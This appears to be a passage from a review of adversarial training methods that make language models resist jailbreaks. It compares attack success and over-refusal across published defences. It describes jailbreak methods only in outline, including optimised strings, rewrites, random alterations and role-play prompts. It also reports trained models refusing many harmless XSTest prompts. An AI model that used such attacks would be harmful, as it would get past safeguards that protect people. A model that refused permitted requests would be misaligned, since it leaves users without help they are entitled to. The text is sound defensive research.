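Much of the evidence on these methods comes from tests on 40 harmful and 40 harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues, Dékány and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all limited their main robustness tests in this way because running the attacks takes a lot of compute.

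Each of the 40 prompts counts for 2.5 percentage points. A sample of this size can reveal a large change, such as a fall in attack success from 87.5% to 17.5% or R2D2's refusal of more than half of the harmless queries, but it is too small to rank two methods that answer 36 and 39 queries. A model with an attack success rate of zero may also still be vulnerable. An attack that worked on 7% of all harmful requests would fail on all of a random 40 about one time in 20. For example, without the optimised strings, MixAT on Zephyr had a best-of-all attack success rate of 0% on 40 requests and 6.7% on 240.

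Repeating an attack can give a different result even when the model and requests stay the same. Dékány and colleagues attacked one CAT model three times, using a second language model to rewrite the requests, and the attack succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of them. The best-of-all attack success rate, which counts a request if any of the attacks tested succeeded on it, was 70%, 40% and 55%. Results varied less for models that were very robust or very weak, so they are least certain for models in between.

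Different groups can also get different results for the same model. This kind of attack had a success rate of about 60% against the released R2D2 model in the tests of Mazeika and colleagues and in the results table of Xhonneux and colleagues, but only 7.5% in the tests of Dékány and colleagues. The choice of requests alone cannot explain such a wide gap, so the attacks probably differed in strength.

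Results also vary between training runs, and using more test prompts can't remove that variation. Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr with MixAT three times, changing only the random seed. The best-of-all attack success rate was 12.5% each time, but the models answered 62.8%, 74% and 88.4% of the 250 safe XSTest prompts. Similarly, three versions of Llama-3-8B trained with CAT answered 65%, 85% and 100% of the simple harmless queries. Their range is as wide as the gap between the two WARDEN variants, so a convincing comparison of those variants would need several runs of each.

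The choice of harmless prompts matters at least as much as their number. The CAT model that answered 97.5% of the simple queries answered only 50.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, and adding more simple queries would not have revealed this difference.

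## Experiments that train on a wider range of harmful prompts

A reworded request can get past an adversarially trained model because nothing like it appeared in training. Distributional adversarial training (DAT), which Hu and colleagues introduced in February 2026, addresses this by generating many new harmful prompts, then attacking the embeddings of each one. Adversarial self-distillation (ASD), from October 2026, also trains on a wide mix of attacks but changes what the model learns from them. Both methods substantially lowered best-of-all attack success, but neither solved over-refusal.

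### How DAT generates its prompts

An ordinary language model estimates the probability of an answer given a prompt. To find the many prompts that could lead to one harmful answer, a trainer needs the probability of a prompt given the answer. A diffusion language model can provide this because it fills in missing text anywhere in a passage, whereas most language models write from left to right. The trainer keeps the harmful answer fixed and has the diffusion model fill in the prompt.

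Hu and colleagues did this for 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench's training set. The diffusion model wrote 1,000 candidate prompts for each behaviour. They tried the candidates on the model they wanted to protect and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful answers, according to a judge model. Training then solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}},\ x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L_{\text{adv}}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] + \lambda\,L_{\text{KL}}(\theta).$$

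$\mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}}$ is the set of harmful answers, and $p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)$ is the diffusion model's distribution over prompts for the answer $y$. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the sum of the toward and away parts. $L_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL form of the retain term, computed on ordinary conversations, and $\lambda$ is its weight.

### The fidelity bound

Hu and colleagues prove that training on generated prompts can stand in for training on real ones if the diffusion model imitates real prompts well enough. They measure the mismatch by the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If 30% of the real prompts for some answer are in the past tense but only 10% of the generated ones are, the distance is at least 0.2. Suppose the average distance over harmful answers is at most $\varepsilon$, and the loss after the attack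 always lies between $-M$ and $M$. Then

$$|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) - R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)| \le 2M\varepsilon,$$

where $R_{\text{pop}}$ is the population robust risk over harmful answers and the prompts that lead to them, and $R_{\text{diff}}$ is the same average with generated prompts. The proof is short. For any one answer, replacing one distribution of prompts with another changes the average of such a loss by at most $2M$ times the distance between them, and averaging over answers gives the result.

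With $M = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two risks differ by at most 1. With $\varepsilon = 1$ the limit is 10, which adds no information, since both risks lie between $-5$ and $5$ anyway. Nobody has measured $\varepsilon$ for the diffusion model. The loss also has no lower limit, because its away part is a logarithm. Hu and colleagues note that clipping the loss would supply one, but they trained without the cut-offs that CAT had used. They also trained on the 16 most effective prompts out of 1,000, which is not a random sample from the diffusion model. The theorem therefore explains the idea but guarantees little about the trained models, and it doesn't cover harmless prompts.

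The experiments give better support for training on a wider range of prompts. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of new prompts written by a diffusion model fell from 54% to 22% on Llama-3-8B, while compliance on XSTest stayed at about 40%. Prompt quality also mattered. At equal compliance, a model trained on the 16 best prompts per behaviour withstood the attack on 78% of requests, compared with 46% for a model trained on a single good prompt per behaviour. A model trained on the 16 worst prompts, which mostly fail even against an undefended model, withstood it on only 39%.

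### DAT against earlier methods

Hu and colleagues tested DAT and several earlier defences on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The "attack success" columns cover four kinds of attack: an optimised string, a second language model that rewrites the request, many random alterations of the text, and prompts written by a diffusion model. The best-of-all figure also includes 1,000 repetitions of the plain request, which rarely succeeded against the adversarially trained models.

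| Model and training | Attack success: string / rewriting / random / diffusion | Best-of-all | XSTest safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, none | 39% / 30% / 99% / 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% / 13% / 0% / 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% / 15% / 0% / 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% / 9% / 56% / 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT with some optimised strings | 4% / 3% / 2% / 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
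| Generated prompts, no embedding attack | 20% / 13% / 88% / 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% / 8% / 0% / 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 92% / 45% / 98% / 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
| CAT | 9% / 14% / 11% / 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
| MixAT with some optimised strings | 5% / 2% / 0% / 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| DAT | 5% / 0% / 2% / 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

DAT's lead comes almost entirely from the diffusion-written prompts, and DAT was trained on prompts from the same kind of generator. The test used different requests, so the lead isn't due to memorisation, but only DAT had been trained on this kind of attack. Without that attack, DAT's best-of-all rate on Llama would be between 8% and 18%, and MixAT's between 4% and 10%. The results show that DAT fixed a weakness in earlier methods, but not that it is more robust in general.

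The same attack is why MixAT looks so much weaker here than in its own tests, which included no attack that revealed this vulnerability. *MixAT* reported best-of-all rates of 15% on Llama-3-8B and 5% on Qwen2.5-14B for this variant, against 77% and 75% in the retest. No other attack in the retest succeeded on more than 5% of requests.

DAT needs both its generated prompts and its embedding attack. Training on generated prompts alone gave good protection against other generated prompts but almost none against random alterations. Adding the embedding attack fixed that weakness but lowered XSTest compliance from 53.6% to 46.4%.

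On Llama, DAT answered as many safe prompts as CAT did, which suggests that training on a wider range of harmful prompts doesn't increase over-refusal. However, the retain term's weight was 0.45 for DAT and 0.25 for CAT, which confounds the comparison. On Qwen, where the weights were equal, DAT answered 8 points fewer safe prompts than CAT, but it also trained against twice as many attack steps. Either way, most of the over-refusal was already present with CAT.

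### Retests of latent adversarial training and circuit breakers

The latent adversarial training model in the table comes from Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. In their own tests, the method kept Llama-3-8B's compliance with harmless requests at 99.8%, and no attack succeeded on more than 7% of harmful ones. They used GPT-4 to write harmless requests in the style of the harmful ones, and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. Hu and colleagues measured 44.4% compliance on XSTest. The test with the 40 simple harmless queries had similarly failed to detect over-refusal.

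Circuit breakers are an alternative to adversarial training that uses no attacker during training. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a model to change its hidden state while it produces a harmful answer. The loss on harmful text is $\max(0, \cos(h, h_0))$, where $h_0$ is the original model's hidden state and $h$ is the new one, and it is zero once the two are at right angles. On harmless text, a retain term penalises the distance $\|h - h_0\|$. Across ten tests, the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 38.1% to 3.8%.

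In the retest by Hu and colleagues, circuit breakers did worst of all the finished defences against random alterations but had by far the best score on XSTest. That score is not comparable with the others, because Zou and colleagues had put XSTest into the retain set, so the model had been trained on the test questions. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the refusal rate of a model with circuit breakers rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, so some over-refusal appeared outside XSTest. The XSTest result suggests that a retain term can preserve answers to alarming-sounding prompts that are in the retain set, but it can't show whether the benefit extends to new ones.

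### What the retain weight buys

A single pair of numbers for each method does not show whether other settings would have balanced robustness and compliance better, so Hu and colleagues trained several versions of Llama-3-8B with different retain weights and numbers of attack steps. They plotted each model's XSTest compliance against the share of requests on which it withstood diffusion-written prompts. DAT was more robust than CAT and MixAT at every level of compliance they compared.

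The curve also shows that DAT was about as robust as the earlier methods at settings where compliance was close to the original model's 66%. In the main results, those methods withstood diffusion-written prompts on only 6% to 23% of requests. Most of DAT's extra protection therefore seems to disappear once the retain term is strong enough to restore normal compliance. DAT's curve is better than the older ones, but robustness still falls steeply as compliance rises, and the curve covers only the attack that favours DAT most.

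### Learning from the model's own refusals

CAT, MixAT and DAT all train the model towards a prescribed refusal. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) argue in *Adversarial Self-Distillation* that the loss covers only the words of that refusal and of one listed harmful answer, so the training doesn't determine what an attacked model does after it begins to comply in some other way. They prove that two models can have the same training loss even though one always returns to a refusal after such an opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model's behaviour after one partial reply can be independent of its behaviour after any other, which isn't possible in real networks because they share weights.

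ASD uses the model as its own teacher. The student receives the attacked prompt $\tilde{x}$, and a frozen copy, the teacher, receives the original request $x$, which it normally refuses. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Attack the current model with several methods and keep the prompts that succeed.
2. Let the student write its own reply $y$ to an attacked prompt.
3. If a judge model rates the reply harmful, compare the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the next token at every position in it.
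4. Adjust the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Writing $p_t$ for the student's distribution over the next token after the partial reply $y_{<t}$, and $q_t$ for the teacher's, the loss at each position is approximately

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t) = \sum_v p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}.$$

Suppose the student, under attack, has a 90% chance of continuing to comply, while the teacher has a 5% chance. The loss is 2.38. It falls to 0.83 when the student's probability drops to 50%, and to zero when it matches the teacher's. Training thus corrects the student partway through a harmful reply, at the points the student itself reaches.

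Akhondzadeh and colleagues also bound how far the student can differ from the teacher. Let $r_S$ and $r_T$ be the probabilities that the student and the teacher end up refusing after a given partial reply, and let $K$ be the total KL divergence over the rest of the reply. Then $|r_S - r_T| \le \sqrt{K/2}$. If the teacher refuses 95% of the time and $K = 0.02$, the student refuses at least 85% of the time. But once $K$ reaches 2, the bound no longer limits the difference, and an average divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 2.56 over a 256-token reply. The bound also assumes a reliable teacher, and the actual training departs from the theory in several ways.

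ASD's retain term applies the same loss to harmless prompts, which the student and teacher see in identical form. The loss takes the two distributions in the opposite order from DAT's retain term. If the original model refuses a harmless prompt 2% of the time, ASD penalises a refusal rate of 50% more heavily than DAT does (1.27 against 0.60). As the refusal rate approaches 100%, however, DAT's penalty grows without limit, whereas ASD's never exceeds 3.91. The student becomes the next teacher at the end of each iteration, so ASD's retain term holds the model close to its previous version rather than to the original. A little over-refusal from each iteration can therefore accumulate.

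### ASD results

Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained on the same 100 behaviours as DAT and tested on the same 100 JailbreakBench requests. They also reran the released models of several earlier defences.

| Model and training | Attack success: string / rewriting / random / diffusion | Best-of-all | XSTest safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 91% / 92% / 99% / 98% | 100% | 84.0% |
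| DAT | 6% / 35% / 1% / 11% | 44% | 50.0% |
| ASD, 5 iterations | 0% / 3% / 0% / 11% | 14% | 31.2% |
| DAT, then 2 iterations of ASD | 0% / 0% / 0% / 1% | 1% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, none | 59% / 70% / 100% / 99% | 100% | 80.0% |
| DAT | 2% / 38% / 0% / 15% | 47% | 42.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 11% / 56% / 0% / 92% | 96% | 52.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% / 48% / 59% / 92% | 98% | 79.2% |
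| ASD, 7 iterations | 0% / 0% / 3% / 0% | 8% | 44.0% |

On Qwen, ASD was much more robust than DAT but answered fewer than a third of the safe prompts. Most of the gain was against the rewriting attack, which ASD's training included and DAT's did not. ASD was trained on every kind of attack in this table, so its low best-of-all rates show how well it resists familiar attacks on new requests, but are little evidence of how well it resists unfamiliar attacks.

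On Llama, ASD beat DAT on both measures. It already did so after three iterations, with a best-of-all rate of 34% against DAT's 47%, and 60% of the safe prompts answered against 42.4%. For this model, Akhondzadeh and colleagues had replaced half of the ordinary conversations in the retain set with safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, none of them from XSTest. This may explain why Llama kept more of its compliance than Qwen, but they also changed the learning rate and told the teacher to refuse, so the cause is uncertain. The 8% figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because they chose to report iteration 7 for its best-of-all rate on the test requests, which was the lowest of any iteration. Iterations 9 and 10 had rates of 14% and 16%.

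The results on partial replies are mixed too. When replies had to begin with eight tokens of a compliant answer, DAT-trained Qwen no longer refused outright and mostly produced broken text, while ASD-trained Qwen still often refused. The DAT- and ASD-trained versions of Llama each complied 9% of the time, but the DAT version explicitly refused more often (16% against 6%). These results support ASD's central aim, teaching a model to turn back after it has started to comply, only on Qwen.

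### The same models, scored twice

Both groups tested several of the same released models, but their results differ too much to combine. Each cell below gives the figure from Hu and colleagues first, then the one from Akhondzadeh and colleagues.

| Model | Rewriting attack succeeds | Best-of-all | XSTest safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no defence | 30% / 70% | 100% / 100% | 66.0% / 80.0% |
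| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 8% / 38% | 36% / 47% | 46.4% / 42.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 9% / 48% | 94% / 98% | 67.2% / 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no defence | 45% / 92% | 100% / 100% | 74.8% / 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 0% / 35% | 18% / 44% | 46.4% / 50.0% |

The second group used a stronger version of the rewriting attack than Hu and colleagues did. In the second group's tests, the figures on Qwen were 14% for ASD and 44% for DAT. Comparing ASD's 14% with the 18% that Hu and colleagues reported for DAT would make the two methods look about equal.

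The XSTest scores don't differ by a constant amount between tests, so no simple correction works. DAT lowered Llama's compliance by 20 points in the first set of tests and 38 points in the second. The gap is wider for MixAT with optimised strings, where *MixAT* reports a fall of 50 points, from 98% for the undefended Llama-3-8B to 47.6% for the trained model, and Hu and colleagues found a fall of 20. The trained model scored about the same in both sets of tests, so the difference comes almost entirely from the undefended model's score. Any statement about how much over-refusal a method causes therefore needs a baseline from the same tests.

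### What happens without the retain term

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also removed the retain term, which is the clearest test so far of its effect. They trained Llama-3-8B with ASD and, separately, with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the student learns to copy the teacher's written refusal to the original request. Both methods used the same initial set of attacks.

| Training | Iterations | Best-of-all attack success | XSTest safe prompts answered | MMLU |
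|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 80.0% | 63.8% |
| ASD with retain term | 1 | 98% | 75.6% | 63.9% |
| ASD without | 1 | 1% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| Fine-tuning with retain term | 1 | 51% | 40.4% | 63.9% |
| Fine-tuning with retain term | 2 | 42% | 6.8% | 63.8% |
| Fine-tuning with retain term | 3 | 2% | 3.6% | 63.5% |
| Fine-tuning without | 1 | 4% | 1.2% | 63.5% |

Without a retain term, both methods produced models that refused all or nearly all prompts after one iteration. Their attack success rates of 1% and 4% would look excellent in a paper that reported only robustness.

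In the ablation, ASD with the retain term kept its compliance after one iteration but gained almost no robustness. Fine-tuning had the term throughout, and its compliance still collapsed by the third iteration. A retain term slows the slide towards refusing everything but doesn't reliably stop it, at least when the term consists of ordinary conversations. The table also doesn't prove that ASD is the better method, because the two versions with a retain term had reached very different levels of robustness after one iteration. Each row is also a single training run.

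### One stock refusal

DAT-trained Qwen flatly refused 112 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, each time with the same sentence, "Sorry, I can't do that." Akhondzadeh and colleagues also collected 100,000 replies from each model to plain harmful requests. The undefended model produced 99,699 different replies, while the DAT version produced 268, and one reply accounted for 99.66% of the DAT version's output. ASD preserved the variety, with 99,981 different replies. DAT had a similar effect on Llama.

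The sentence is probably a copy of the training target. *MixAT*, which like DAT builds on CAT, used exactly these words as its only safe answer. To check what DAT had changed, Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured how likely each model found various fixed texts as replies to harmful requests. The figures are changes in the average log-probability per token, relative to the undefended Qwen:

| Training | Own usual refusal | Refusals typical of other models | Generic refusals | Harmful answers |
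|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAT | +4.03 | −32.8 | −45.5 | −105.8 |
| ASD | +1.04 | +1.59 | +0.75 | −0.83 |

DAT made one refusal sentence far more likely and everything else, including other refusals, far less likely. It taught the model to produce a particular string more than to refuse in general. The "away" term in the loss keeps pushing unless a cutoff stops it, which may explain the very large negative figures.

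A stock refusal can't fully explain over-refusal, since ASD-trained Qwen doesn't have one and did worse on XSTest. Only 1 of its refusals was flat, while 169 were indirect. One called terminating a Python process inappropriate and then gave the commands for doing it. If indirect refusals counted as answers, compliance would be 98.8% for ASD and 54.4% for DAT, putting ASD ahead. That would be too generous to ASD, because many indirect refusals may contain nothing useful, but a user would often get more from ASD than one would expect from its 31.2% compliance rate.

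### Which safe prompts the models refuse

The refusals are not spread evenly over XSTest. These are the shares of safe prompts that Qwen2.5-14B refused, flatly or indirectly:

| Category | No defence | DAT | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent words in a harmless setting | 12% | 88% | 92% |
| Definitions of unsafe words | 0% | 76% | 92% |
| Real discrimination, nonsensical group | 40% | 60% | 84% |
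| Private details of fictional characters | 72% | 88% | 84% |
| Violent words with a harmless target | 4% | 36% | 80% |
| Words with a second, innocent meaning | 8% | 20% | 68% |
| Figures of speech | 4% | 28% | 64% |
| Nonsensical discrimination, real group | 12% | 32% | 56% |
| Historical events | 0% | 56% | 44% |
| Private details of public entities | 8% | 8% | 16% |

Refusals rose markedly on definition questions such as "What is LSD?", from the set by Röttger and colleagues. The undefended model refused none of these. ASD's refusal rate exceeds DAT's most on harmless targets (how to gut a fish, for example), words with two meanings and figures of speech. In all three categories, only the context makes the alarming word harmless. Akhondzadeh and colleagues read this as a sign that the model reacts to surface cues, but caution that the pattern alone doesn't identify the mechanism.

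### Why exam scores miss the problem

The model that ASD produced without a retain term answered none of XSTest's safe prompts, yet it scored 63.0% on MMLU, less than one point below the undefended model. As in the tests of R2D2, the usual scoring only compares the listed options, so a model that ranks them correctly scores well even if it refuses to answer when asked a question directly.

Counting refusals on ordinary benchmarks doesn't detect much over-refusal, because the questions contain little that sounds dangerous. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences that add protective text to the prompt. Both kept refusals below 1% on average across science, mathematics and programming questions, but raised the refusal rate on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points.

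Models with higher exam scores can refuse more safe prompts. On Qwen, ASD scored higher than DAT on MMLU (78.2% against 77.3%) and on two sets of science questions, but answered far fewer safe prompts. The three *MixAT* runs whose XSTest scores spanned about 26 points had almost the same average exam scores, between 63.8% and 64.4%.

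## Experiments in which a second language model plays the attacker

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker was a search procedure that looked for the worst change to each prompt. The attacker can also be a language model that learns to write prompts on which the defended model fails. Given a seed request $s$, the attacker $\rho$ writes a prompt $x$, the defender $\pi$ writes a reply $y$, and a judge, usually another model, gives the defender a score $r$. If the attacker simply wants that score to be low, the problem is

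$$\min_{\rho}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho(\cdot\mid s),\ y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

The two models play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The attacker's strategy is a probability distribution over prompts, and the perturbation set is every prompt the attacker can write, including the reworded requests that string and embedding attacks miss. Gradients can't be passed back from the judge's score through the words of a prompt, so both models learn from sampled text. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring text more likely, and preference learning makes the better of two texts more likely. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither model can gain by changing only its own strategy.

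### A two-by-two example

Suppose the attacker can send either a disguised harmful request or a harmless request that sounds harmful. The defender can't tell them apart, so it can only answer or refuse. The table gives the defender's payoff, and the attacker's payoff is the negative of that.

| Defender's choice | Disguised harmful request | Harmless request that sounds harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | −3 | 0 |
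| Refuse | 0 | −c |

With $c = 0$, the attacker is rewarded only for harmful answers. If the defender ever answers, the attacker does best by sending only harmful requests. The defender then does best by refusing, so in equilibrium it always refuses.

When $c = 1$, always refusing no longer works, because the attacker would send only harmless requests and gain 1 each time. The defender instead answers with the probability $q$ that makes its expected loss the same for harmful and harmless requests, so $3q = c(1-q)$ and $q = c/(3+c)$. It answers 25% of the time when $c = 1$, 50% when $c = 3$ and 75% when $c = 9$.

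The penalty stops the defender from refusing everything, but the defender then answers harmful requests as often as harmless ones. A defender that could tell them apart would incur no loss on either kind of request. The harmless prompts are useful mainly because they create an incentive to learn the difference.

In actual training, the seed data usually fix the mix of harmful and harmless requests, and the attacker only rewrites them. If the two kinds are equally common and $c = 1$, always refusing gives an average loss of 0.5 per request, and always answering gives 1.5. A defender that can't tell the two kinds apart will therefore still refuse everything unless $c$ is at least 3.

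### Self-play with one model

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single model to play both attacker and defender. Their method, Self-RedTeam, starts from equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, disguising the harmful ones and making the harmless ones look suspicious. The defender replies to the rewritten and the original requests. The model reasons privately before writing in either role.

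A safety classifier then checks whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. If each part of the reward is worth 1, the defender gets +2 for answering a harmless request or refusing a harmful one, 0 for refusing a harmless one and −2 for a harmful answer to a harmful request. The attacker gets the opposite, plus a bonus for preserving the intent of the seed.

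Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender gives a safe reply to every prompt. If some prompt drew an unsafe reply, the attacker could send only that prompt, and the defender would do better by refusing everything. The proof assumes that a refusal never scores below zero, and "safe" means safe according to the judge. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not show that training reaches such an equilibrium.

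The theorem doesn't rule out over-refusal either. Refusing everything is an equilibrium if some prompt has no reply that scores higher than a refusal. The attacker can keep sending that prompt, and neither side gains by changing. To connect the theorem to their training, Liu and colleagues add a constraint that the defender must not refuse harmless requests. However, this constraint forbids the always-refusing defender, which the proof uses as its fallback. The argument then works only if the defender can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

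### AdvGame and the case against a zero-sum game

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, gave the two players separate weights and separate aims. Their method, AdvGame, solves two linked problems:

$$\max_{\rho}\ \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{att}}]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{def}}]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

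The KL terms keep each model close to its starting point, so that it continues to write readable text. The rewards depend on the seed request:

| Seed request | Defender's aim | Attacker's aim in AdvGame | Attacker's aim if zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | deflect | get a compliant answer | get any poor deflection |
| Harmless | comply | get a deflection | get any unhelpful answer |

Deflecting means engaging with the topic without giving the requested help, for example by explaining why explosives release energy. The judge is instructed to rate this above a flat refusal. The attacker also writes harmless prompts and tries to make them look harmful enough for the defender to deflect. A prompt that changes the seed's intent automatically loses the comparison to one that keeps it.

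Paulus and colleagues reject the zero-sum version because it makes the attacker's task too easy. The attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. With the swapped rewards, the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. The objection applies less to Self-RedTeam's actual rewards. If the classifier labels gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal, the defender receives the full reward for producing it in response to a harmless request, and the attacker gains nothing.

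Each training step runs as follows:

1. The attacker writes two prompts from the same seed.
2. The defender writes two replies to each prompt that keeps the seed's intent.
3. The judge picks the better reply to each prompt, then compares the two winning replies by the attacker's criterion to pick the better prompt.
4. Both models update their weights.

Let $g(y)$ be the change in the log-probability of a reply $y$ since training began. For a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the defender's loss is

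$$\log\Big(1+e^{-\beta\,(g(y_w)-g(y_l))}\Big).$$

The loss starts at 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the preferred reply and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63. The attacker's loss has the same form, with prompts in place of replies.

The attacker and defender train at the same time so that each adapts to the other's current behaviour. Paulus and colleagues consider training them in turns inefficient and potentially unstable, but none of their experiments tests this by changing only the timing. They keep the two models' weights separate because a model that can write harmful attacks on request is not a safe defender.

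They also argue that the game has a unique Nash equilibrium, assuming that each model can set the probability of every text independently and that the judge's choices follow a standard model based on differences in reward. This does not show that training converges. The equilibrium defender is also given the original seed and whether it was harmful, whereas the real one receives only the rewritten prompt. In the two-by-two example, that extra information would remove the conflict between robustness and compliance.

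### Robustness and benign compliance

Paulus and colleagues tested both methods on two small models. They trained on the plain requests in the WildJailbreak dataset and tested on its harmful and harmless requests written in the style of real jailbreak attempts. The role-play prompts tell a model to act as a character without restrictions. The first four columns of figures are attack success rates, and the last two are benign compliance rates.

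| Model and training | WildJailbreak, harmful | Role-play | Second model rewrites | Optimised string | WildJailbreak, harmless | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 69.6% | 36.3% | 45.0% | 61.6% | 100% | 82.4% |
| Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 36.3% | 37.2% | 23.4% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 8.5% | 10.3% | 7.2% | 25.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 58.6% | 49.3% | 42.5% | 42.8% | 98.8% | 84.4% |
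| Self-RedTeam | 11.5% | 32.3% | 23.7% | 25.3% | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| AdvGame | 6.4% | 42.0% | 9.1% | 24.4% | 69.9% | 88.0% |

AdvGame gave strong protection against rewritten requests, the main weakness of R2D2 and CAT, and on Qwen it only slightly reduced compliance with harmless requests. It also preserved general ability. MMLU scores barely changed, and on Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares open-ended answers, Qwen's score rose from 55.5% to 61.3% and Llama's from 33.6% to 41.0%. Optimised strings still worked about a quarter of the time, which is unsurprising because the attacker learns to write ordinary language.

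After training, the Llama model answered more of XSTest's safe prompts, but the share of WildJailbreak's harmless jailbreak-style prompts it answered fell by nearly 30 percentage points. Paulus and colleagues explain that XSTest measures refusals triggered by alarming words, while the WildJailbreak prompts measure refusals triggered by the structure of a request. They suspect that the Llama attacker was too weak to write difficult harmless prompts, so the defender had little practice with them. Training the Llama defender against the Qwen attacker would directly test this explanation.

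Since AdvGame teaches deflection, a compliance test that looks only for refusals could also miss some unhelpful replies.

AdvGame answered more safe prompts than the released Llama-3-8B models trained with latent adversarial training or circuit breakers, but it was no more robust. It answered 88% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 62% for latent adversarial training and 82.4% for circuit breakers. HarmBench's precomputed attacks succeeded 7.4% of the time against AdvGame, 7.0% against latent adversarial training and 7.3% against circuit breakers. Role-play prompts succeeded 42% of the time against AdvGame and at most 1% of the time against the other two.

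In one experiment on Qwen, the attacker learned to write in the right format but never got better at attacking. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak still fell from 69.6% to 16.6%, and the full method lowered it to 8.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from the defender practising on prompts that a language model had written, and less came from training the attacker.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern. On Qwen2.5-14B, training the defender on fixed prompts lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 74.2% to 50.5%, and self-play lowered it to 37.2%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 67.5% to 25.9% with fixed prompts and to 21.4% with self-play. XSTest compliance was almost the same with either kind of training.

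Both of these Self-RedTeam figures include a retain term made from the original model's answers. Without it, the 14B Qwen model was more robust, at 27.2%, but its win rate against GPT-4o on general instructions fell from 38% to 21%. Private reasoning mattered most on Llama. With neither reasoning nor the retain term, the model answered only 52.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, and adding reasoning alone raised this to 85.2%. Testing only on XSTest would have missed this over-refusal, because the model without either addition still answered 98.5% of XSTest's safe prompts.

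### A generator against a safety classifier

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, applied the idea to a safety classifier instead of a chat model. If such a classifier screens prompts, each harmless prompt it flags becomes a refusal for the user. A generator takes a text with a known label $l$, safe or unsafe, and writes a new text $t$ that should have the same label. The game is

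$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim p_\phi}\big[-\log p_\theta(l\mid t)\big]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(p_\phi\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the classifier and $p_\phi$ is the generator. The generator gains from errors in both directions. If the classifier gives a harmless medical question a 20% chance of being safe, the generator's reward is 1.61, but at 90% it is only 0.11. The starting data include safe medical, legal and political questions. Deng and colleagues also removed some of the harmful examples dominated by words such as "kill", so that the classifier would not rely on them.

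They prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium and that alternating best responses converge to it at a steady rate. The proof treats the players as freely chosen probability distributions rather than neural networks. It assumes a finite number $N$ of possible texts, a minimum probability for each text and each label, and a large enough $\beta$.

That last condition is very demanding. The proof requires $\beta$ to exceed at least $4/(\gamma\alpha)$, where $\gamma$ is the minimum probability of a label and $\alpha$ is the minimum probability of a text. Since $\gamma$ can't exceed $1/2$ and $\alpha$ can't exceed $1/N$, $\beta$ must be greater than $8N$. A value that large would hold the generator almost exactly at its starting point. The experiments used $\beta = 0.01$, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

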